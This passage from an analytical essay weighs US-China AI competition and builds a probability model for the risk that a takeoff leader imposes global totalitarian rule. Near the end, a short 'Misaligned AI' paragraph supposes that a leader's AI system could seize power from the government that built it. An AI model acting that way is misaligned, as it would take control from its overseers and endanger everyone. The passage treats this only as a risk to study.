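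By a rough calculation, China is limited more by chips than by electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest system used about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as a comparable Nvidia system. To match 10 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, China would need 23 gigawatts of Huawei hardware, which would use only about 2% of the electricity the country generates. But it would also need about 16 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which would take 26 years to make at the rate Huawei planned for 2026.

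Factories and robots also matter less until AI can run them. The 2026 AI Index reports a success rate of only 12% for robots on real-world tasks. Most industrial robots today repeat fixed movements and couldn't build a factory by themselves. China's two million robots are mainly evidence that it can manufacture, install and maintain robots in large numbers. That ability would be valuable once better software existed.

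China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in most electric motors. If the United States tried to build millions of robots, it would at first depend on Chinese materials, much as Chinese AI depends on foreign chips.

### Use of AI at home

In August 2025, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan calls for China to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035.

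These targets are ambitious but easy to meet on paper. If every new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 70% with little effect on productivity. Qian warns that foreigners often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

Estimates of generative AI use in China vary widely. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people used it in the second half of that year, compared with 28% in the United States, though its estimate probably missed users of some Chinese services. Neither figure shows that China is ahead in adoption, which the experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 had thought possible.

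The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy use Chinese open-weight models, mainly because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States may lose ground to these cheaper models because it has bet on frontier models. If so, China could gain influence in a slow takeoff without having the best model.

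### Which economic problems would hold AI back

China's economy has serious problems, though most of them would do little to slow an AI programme in the next few years.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2025 | 5.0% officially | About 2% |
| House prices, 2025 | Down about 3% (new homes) | Up 1–2% |
| Consumer prices, 2025 | Unchanged | Up about 2.7% |
| Local government debt, including financing companies in China | Roughly 80% of GDP | Roughly 12% of GDP |
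| Youth unemployment, late 2025 | About 16.5%, excluding students | About 10% |
| Population change, 2025 | Down 3.4 million | Up about 1.8 million |

The official growth figure may be too high. The research firm Rhodium Group put growth at 2.5–3%. Even so, China's output is worth nearly $20 trillion a year, so an AI programme that cost $100 billion a year would take about 0.5% of it. The government could pay for that despite falling house prices and slow growth. It would have more trouble finding enough advanced chips to buy.

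Local debt and falling prices are more likely to slow adoption. Indebted cities have less money for AI in schools and hospitals, and companies whose prices are falling have less to spend on software. Around 300 million Chinese people also live on less than $8.30 a day, according to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. Employers have less reason to replace workers who earn so little.

Youth unemployment could make the government cautious about AI that replaces graduates, since it fears unrest. Population decline, by contrast, gives the government a reason to automate. The decline is too slow to affect a takeoff that lasts months, since a loss of 3.4 million people is only about 0.24% of the population. Over twenty years, the loss of workers could matter a great deal if machines still couldn't replace them.

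### General AI or applications

Chinese leaders mostly discuss AI as a tool for the economy and the state. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and the AI Plus plan followed a few months later. The Ideas Letter contrasts this focus on applications with the American fixation on AGI, and adds that *tongyong*, the Chinese word for "general" in AGI, suggests something in wide use. So the Politburo's 2023 call for attention to *tongyong* AI could have meant AI that can do everything a human can, or AI with many uses.

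The government's actions also suggest that AGI isn't its overriding goal. A government determined to build AGI first would probably gather the country's best chips in one or two laboratories and buy every foreign chip it could. Instead, China's chips are spread among many competing companies. In 2025, its regulators discouraged firms from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. That makes sense if the government is preparing for a long contest, but not if it expects an intelligence explosion in two years.

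Some Chinese companies want to build general AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called superintelligence the ultimate aim. The House committee argues that the state backs Chinese developers with policy and capital as part of a strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese open models. That strategy could help the developers build more advanced systems, but it is mainly evidence that China wants influence over users.

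The leadership could also change its mind. According to The Ideas Letter, the 1991 Gulf War showed Chinese leaders how far behind their army was, and they ordered it to prepare for high-tech war. A dramatic American advance in AI might prompt a similar change. A ten-year takeoff would give China time to reorganise its laboratories and build more chip factories, but in six months it could move its existing chips into one project and make few new ones.

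An emphasis on applications does nothing to stop the party from entrenching itself at home. The Ideas Letter describes how the party has used each new technology to watch society more closely and detect discontent before it becomes organised. If AI Plus succeeds, the state will have AI in its offices, hospitals and police stations even if no Chinese company builds AGI.

### The dialogue with the United States

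Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold further talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean the talks are only about systems far more capable than humans. The Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but didn't adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

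Experts expect the channel to cover accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or shutting down a hospital. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to mention. McGuire thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

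In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The announced terms cover talks and warnings but don't limit how fast either country develops AI. They could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they are unlikely to slow a takeoff unless later rounds produce rules that each side can verify the other is following.

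The United States and China extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November to negotiate a broader agreement. If that agreement includes chips, it could still affect which country leads in AI. China could, for example, offer rare earths in return for easier access to Nvidia's chips.

### How the likely leader depends on takeoff

The United States is ahead in everything that an early software takeoff would use, except perhaps the number of researchers. Most countries that supply chipmaking equipment are US allies. China has its best chance of leading if takeoff is limited mainly by the number of factories, power stations and robots.

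| Kind of takeoff | What matters most | Likely leader |
|---|---|---|
| Software, starting before about 2029 | Frontier models and existing chips | The United States, by a wide margin |
| Chip technology, over several years | Chip design, lithography and memory | The United States and its allies, with China gaining if it can make its own machines |
| Industrial production, over a decade or more | Electricity, manufacturing and robots | China or an American-led bloc |

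As a rough judgement, China's chance of leading the first kind is probably below one in ten. Its chance of leading the last could be close to even, though it would face a bloc that produces more than China and could combine American software with Japanese and German factories.

The start date of a takeoff matters as well as its speed. China might have its own advanced chip industry by 2038, so a Chinese lead is much less worrying if a fast takeoff starts soon than if it starts late.

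China is most likely to lead if takeoff is slow, when a lead of a few months matters least. This partly offsets the added risk of global domination from China's better chance of leading. The exception is an industrial takeoff that keeps accelerating for years, because the country with the largest physical economy could then outgrow the others.

### When China could close the computing gap

McGuire's estimate implies that the gap in new chips will keep widening until at least 2027. After that, the gap depends on how quickly each country's stock of computing power grows. If the United States begins with five times as much computing power as China, the time China needs to catch up is the logarithm of 5 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of China's growth factor to that of the United States.

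| American growth each year | Chinese growth each year | Time for China to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | Never |
| 3 times | 4 times | 5.6 years |
| 2 times | 3 times | 4.0 years |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 2.3 years |

These growth rates are illustrative. The last two rows show how electricity could become decisive. If China had solved its chip problem while American companies had to wait years to connect new data centres to the grid, China could quickly overtake the United States.

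China will probably not solve its chip problem until the 2030s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a type of machine that ASML cannot sell to China. The government hoped to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Mass production would come later. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in large volumes only around 2019. China should be faster because it knows the method works and has hired former ASML engineers. Even if it needed only half of ASML's 13 years, mass production would start in about 2032.

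### What could break the pattern

China could erase an American lead in models overnight by **stealing model weights**, but it would still have fewer chips. If it had a fifth as many as the United States, it could run only a fifth as many copies of the stolen model. In a fast takeoff, it would also have to steal each new version or fall behind again within weeks.

However, China could narrow this gap by pooling its chips. Suppose the largest American project uses a fifth of American computing power, because several companies compete and most chips serve customers. If China put half of its computing power into one project, the American project would have only twice as much. Combining theft with pooled chips is therefore the most plausible way for China to lead an early software takeoff.

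Relaxing export controls would help China more slowly, because companies need time to install chips, but the effect would last. If Nvidia sold China half as many chips each year as it sold in the United States, and Chinese companies bought them all, the gap would shrink from five-fold towards two-fold as old chips wore out. That would take several years, so the sales would matter little in a takeoff that began the following month.

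An American pause would have a similar effect only if China continued and could make progress alone. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. Qian replies that a slowdown wouldn't give China the chips it lacks. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they would also slow down once there were no new American models to copy. A two-week pause like OpenAI's would use up little of a seven-month lead, but a two-year pause would be much riskier, especially if Chinese companies could still buy or rent American chips.

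A war over Taiwan could reverse the pattern most suddenly. The chipmaker TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, still has most of its factories there. A blockade would cut off much of the American supply, while Huawei would lose far less because it already relies mainly on Chinese factories. The United States would keep the chips it had already installed, so it would probably still lead a software takeoff that began within months. If takeoff began five years later, China might have more new chips than anyone else.

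## Combining the assumptions in one calculation

The small probability model below combines takeoff speed, the leading country and adoption elsewhere to calculate the chance of the global domination outcome. Its inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Changing an input shows which way the risk moves and roughly how far, but the total is only as reliable as the inputs.

The model has two kinds of takeoff and two possible leaders. In each of the four combinations, the leader has to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it to impose totalitarian rule that nobody can remove. The total risk is the sum over all four:

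P(domination) = Σ P(takeoff) × P(leader | takeoff) × P(advantage | takeoff) × P(rule imposed | leader, advantage)

The vertical bar means "given".

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | 0.3 (otherwise slow) |
| China leads | 0.15 if takeoff is fast, 0.35 if slow (otherwise the United States) |
| The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage | 0.4 if takeoff is fast, 0.05 if slow |
| The leader imposes totalitarian rule on the world | 0.3 if China leads, 0.05 if the United States leads |

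China has a better chance in a slow takeoff because it would have time to make more chips. Its chance in a fast takeoff is above one in ten because such a takeoff might not begin until the late 2030s.

The two takeoff probabilities add up to 1, so the model assumes that some kind of takeoff happens. If the chance of a takeoff this century were only 50%, every result for global domination would halve. This is one reason not to compare the total directly with Clare's 0.3% or Caplan's 5%.

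### The results

| Takeoff and leader | Chance of this combination | Advantage × rule imposed | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, China | 4.5% | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 0.54% |
| Fast, United States | 25.5% | 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% | 0.51% |
| Slow, China | 24.5% | 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% | 0.37% |
| Slow, United States | 45.5% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.53% |

The risk is 3.5% if takeoff is fast and 0.69% if it is slow. It is 3.13% if China leads and 0.88% if the United States leads.

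A Chinese lead in a fast takeoff is by far the most dangerous combination, but it is the least likely. An American lead in a fast takeoff adds almost as much to the total risk because it is more than five times as likely. Fast takeoffs account for over two thirds of the risk, although they have only a 30% chance of happening.

Ignoring the link between takeoff speed and which country leads would overstate the chance of a totalitarian outcome by about a quarter. Averaged over both kinds of takeoff, the leader has a 15.5% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Averaged over both possible leaders, the chance that the leader would then impose totalitarian rule is 12.25%. Multiplying these gives 1.90%, which is too high because China is less likely to lead in the kind of takeoff where a lead is more likely to bring a decisive advantage. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*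 (2023), which multiplies a long chain of probabilities to forecast advanced AI, warns against using unconditional probabilities in this way.

### Learning that China leads and making China lead

If something made China the leader without changing the odds of a fast takeoff, the risk would be 4.65%, compared with 3.13% when a forecaster learns that China leads.

The two figures differ because a Chinese lead is evidence about takeoff. China is more likely to lead if takeoff is slow, so a forecaster who learns only that China leads should raise the probability of a slow takeoff from 70% to 84%. A slow takeoff is less dangerous, which partly offsets the added risk from a Chinese lead. If someone instead caused China to lead, that would not be evidence about takeoff, and the probability of a slow takeoff would stay at 70%.

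| | Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of slow takeoff | Risk of global domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster learns that China leads | 16% | 84% | 3.13% |
| A policy makes China lead | 30% | 70% | 4.65% |

In both rows, the risk under a Chinese lead is 12% if takeoff is fast and 1.5% if it is slow, and only the weights on these two figures change. If everybody already knew how fast takeoff would be, the difference between learning and making would disappear.

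The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this distinction. He writes P(A | B) for the probability of A after someone observes B, and P(A | do(B)) for its probability after someone brings B about. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, use the example of a garden sprinkler. If you see that a sprinkler is on, you can infer that the season is probably dry. If you turn it on yourself, you can infer nothing about the season. To calculate the effect of turning it on, they remove the link from the season to the sprinkler and leave the rest of the model alone. The same step here removes P(leader | takeoff), sets the leader to China and keeps the original odds of takeoff:

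P(domination | do(China leads)) = 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 4.65%

A forecaster needs the lower figure, 3.13%, while an official judging a policy that would change only which country leads needs the higher one. With the United States as leader, the risk is 0.88% if a forecaster learns that it leads and 0.78% if a policy makes it lead. A policy that changed the leader from the United States to China would therefore add about 3.9 percentage points to the risk, but an official who used the forecaster's figures would expect it to add only about 2.3.

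Sarma and colleagues sensibly recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, because a bare 20% chance of some event does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change it. But a conditional forecast can still mislead an official who treats it as the effect of an action. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a post by the blogger Dynomight, makes this objection to using prediction markets for decisions. People betting on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine will consider how dangerous the no-fly zone is, but also what the decision suggests about his mood and what else he might do. Bets on world domination, conditional on a Chinese lead in AI, would similarly reflect what that lead suggests about takeoff.

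One person replied to the post that prices settle on whichever version of the conditional wins bets, and that decision-makers should use the same version. But the bet pays out according to what happens in worlds where China leads, and in this model most of those worlds have a slow takeoff. A trader who paid 4.65 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if domination occurs would lose money on average.

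### When a policy changes more than the leader

If the United States relaxed its export controls on chips and this raised China's chance of leading by 10 percentage points in both kinds of takeoff, the total risk would rise from 1.53% to 1.92%, with the other inputs unchanged. However, few real policies would change only which country leads.

However, more chips in China would also make the race closer, so the winner would probably have a smaller lead. If that reduced both probabilities of a decisive strategic advantage by a quarter, the total would be 1.44%, slightly lower than before the policy. The one-quarter reduction is invented, and a closer race might bring other dangers, so this isn't an argument for selling the chips. But an analyst who changed only the probability of a Chinese lead could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

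### If China is less likely to impose its rule abroad

The evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would want to govern foreigners is weak, so some readers will find 0.3 too high. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the total risk from 1.53% to 0.93%. The risk is then 1.04% if China leads and 0.88% if the United States does.

These two figures are surprisingly close, given that China is still twice as likely as the United States to abuse a decisive strategic advantage. They are close because China is less likely to gain that advantage. The chance is about 10% if China leads, compared with 18% if the United States leads, because an American lead makes a fast takeoff more likely.

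If China's probability were 0.08, learning that China leads should make a forecaster slightly less worried, since the risk would be 0.83%, compared with 0.88% on learning that the United States leads. But making China the leader would raise the risk from 0.78% to 1.24%. People might therefore agree on every input and still disagree about whether a Chinese lead would be bad news, because some are considering the risk after learning that China leads and others the effect of making it lead.

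### How faster adoption abroad affects each outcome

Faster adoption abroad would make it harder for any leader to dominate the rest of the world. If it cut the chance of a decisive strategic advantage from 0.4 to 0.2 in a fast takeoff and from 0.05 to 0.01 in a slow one, the total risk of global domination would fall from 1.53% to 0.62%.

The risk falls by a larger proportion in a slow takeoff, when other countries have more time to put AI to use. But most of the total reduction (0.53 of 0.91 percentage points) comes in fast takeoffs, because the risk there is larger to begin with.

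Domestic entrenchment needs a separate calculation. For one dictatorship that wants to make itself permanent at home, the risk is the chance that it gets the tools multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds with them. If those chances are 30% and 20%, the risk is 6%. If wider diffusion raises the chance of getting the tools to 60%, the risk doubles to 12%.

| | Global domination | Entrenchment in one dictatorship |
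|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1.53% | 6% |
| Faster adoption abroad and easier access to the tools | 0.62% | 12% |

The risk in one column can change without the other. If access to the tools doubled but adoption elsewhere did nothing to limit the leader, the risk in the first column would stay at 1.53%, while the risk of entrenchment would rise from 6% to 12%. Wider diffusion might also help a dictator's opponents. If it halved his chance of success to 0.1 while doubling his access, the risk of entrenchment would stay at 6%.

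There may also be many such dictatorships. With ten of them, the expected number that become permanent rises from 0.6 to 1.2. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one becomes permanent rises from 46% to 72%. If they all rely on the same system and succeed or fail together, that chance rises only from 6% to 12%, but if one becomes permanent, all ten do.

Whether faster diffusion is good overall depends partly on how many people each outcome affects. Suppose that each of the ten dictatorships rules 1% of the world's population and that global domination covers everyone. Faster diffusion then raises the expected share of humanity living under entrenched national dictatorships by 0.6 percentage points and lowers the expected share living under a world regime by 0.91 points, so it does more good than harm. With sixteen such dictatorships instead of ten, the net effect would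 be slightly harmful. The comparison also treats life under the two outcomes as equally bad, although people in an entrenched national dictatorship might still have somewhere to escape to.

### Why changing one input at a time isn't enough

Analysts usually test models like this by changing one probability at a time, as *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2018) notes. In the table below, each input varies over a wide but arbitrary range while the others keep their original values.

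| Input | Range | Risk of global domination |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.97% to 2.38% |
| China leads, if fast | 0.05 to 0.4 | 1.23% to 2.28% |
| China leads, if slow | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.40% to 1.75% |
| Decisive advantage, if fast | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.74% to 2.58% |
| Decisive advantage, if slow | 0.01 to 0.2 | 1.15% to 2.98% |
| China imposes its rule | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.93% to 2.44% |
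| The United States imposes its rule | 0.01 to 0.2 | 1.03% to 3.40% |

Judging by this table, the risk is between 0.7% and 3.4%. But the inputs multiply one another, so the risk falls to 0.04% if they all take their low values at once and rises to 20.8% if they all take their high values.

Takeoff speed and the leading country interact in this model. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines an interaction as a case where changing two factors together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. Making a fast takeoff certain adds 2.0 percentage points to the original risk, and making China the leader adds 3.1. Making both changes raises the risk to 12%, whereas adding the two separate increases to the original risk would give about 6.6%.

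Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited studies in many fields and found that a large share of them left most combinations of inputs untested. They explain the problem with a cube whose three dimensions represent three inputs. An analyst who starts in the middle and changes one input at a time can reach the centre of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. The equivalent sphere fills less than 4% of the space with the seven inputs in the table, and 0.25% with ten. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) had already made this geometric argument against changing one input at a time.

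A better method is to vary all the inputs together and measure how much each contributes to the spread of the results. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes two such measures. One counts only an input's own effect, and the other also counts its interactions with the other inputs. The two are equal only if the input's effect simply adds to their effects.

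Suppose a risk is the product of three independent numbers, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each number by itself accounts for 24% of the variance (a standard measure of spread) in the risk, or 43% when its interactions with the other two are included. The three separate effects together explain 73% of the variance, and interactions explain the other 27%.

Varying all the inputs together can produce a range so wide that it seems useless. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that this is one reason modellers avoid it, and they warn that some may narrow their inputs to get a more convenient answer. The range here, 0.04% to 20.8%, is wide partly because the input ranges are wide. Still, a person who finds every high value reasonable should be far more worried than someone who accepts the original total.

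Some combinations, however, are much less believable than others. A very high chance that takeoff is fast doesn't fit easily with a very high chance that China would lead a fast takeoff, because the sooner and faster takeoff comes, the less time China has to overcome its shortage of chips. An analyst therefore needs to decide which input values are plausible together before varying them all.

### What the model leaves out

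**More than two speeds of takeoff.** Takeoffs don't divide neatly into fast and slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, uses a baseline of 18 months from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. That is too long for a fast takeoff and rather short for a slow one. Suppose that takeoff has a 20% chance of being fast, 30% of being medium and 50% of being slow. If China leads 20% of medium takeoffs and the leader of a medium takeoff has a 20% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the total becomes 1.64%. Adding the medium category makes little difference with these numbers, though it could matter more if medium takeoffs were much more likely.

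**War.** Rivals might attack before the leader could use its advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that governments will find it hard to judge the balance of power because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Both sides could expect to win, especially if one didn't know the other had broken into its computers. Even a mistaken fear that AI could find and destroy a country's nuclear weapons might make its leaders quicker to use them in a crisis.

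**Misaligned AI.** The leader's AI might take power from the government that built it. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an AI system rather than a state gains the decisive strategic advantage and then causes a catastrophe. Including this possibility in the calculation requires another judgement about takeoff speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* separates the danger of training a more capable system, which depends on how much capability increases, from the danger of using one, which builds up every month. Slowing down might leave more time for safety research but also prolong the danger from systems in use.

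War and misaligned AI could reduce the risk of totalitarian domination, but only through disasters that make the future worse. If one or the other ends the contest first in 30% of the fast takeoffs that would otherwise lead to domination, and in 10% of the slow ones, the risk of domination falls from 1.53% to 1.17%.

In the model, both leaders have the same chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at a given takeoff speed. But more of the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would probably join a coalition against China than against the United States. If this halved China's chance of gaining the advantage, the total would fall to 1.08%. Rendall and colleagues also cite doubts that any advantage would last, since rivals might find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The model has no separate step for keeping the advantage, so the probability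 that the leader imposes permanent rule has to account for whether the advantage lasts.

**A change of regime during takeoff.** The model also treats each leading country's form of government as fixed. Suppose the 0.05 for the United States applies only if it remains a democracy, and there is a 15% chance it becomes an autocracy as likely as China's to impose its rule on the world. The American figure then rises to 0.0875, and the total risk from 1.53% to 2.0%. China could also become more democratic, which would lower the total. If takeoff speed affects how likely either change is, the last step in the model should depend on takeoff speed as well as on which country leads.
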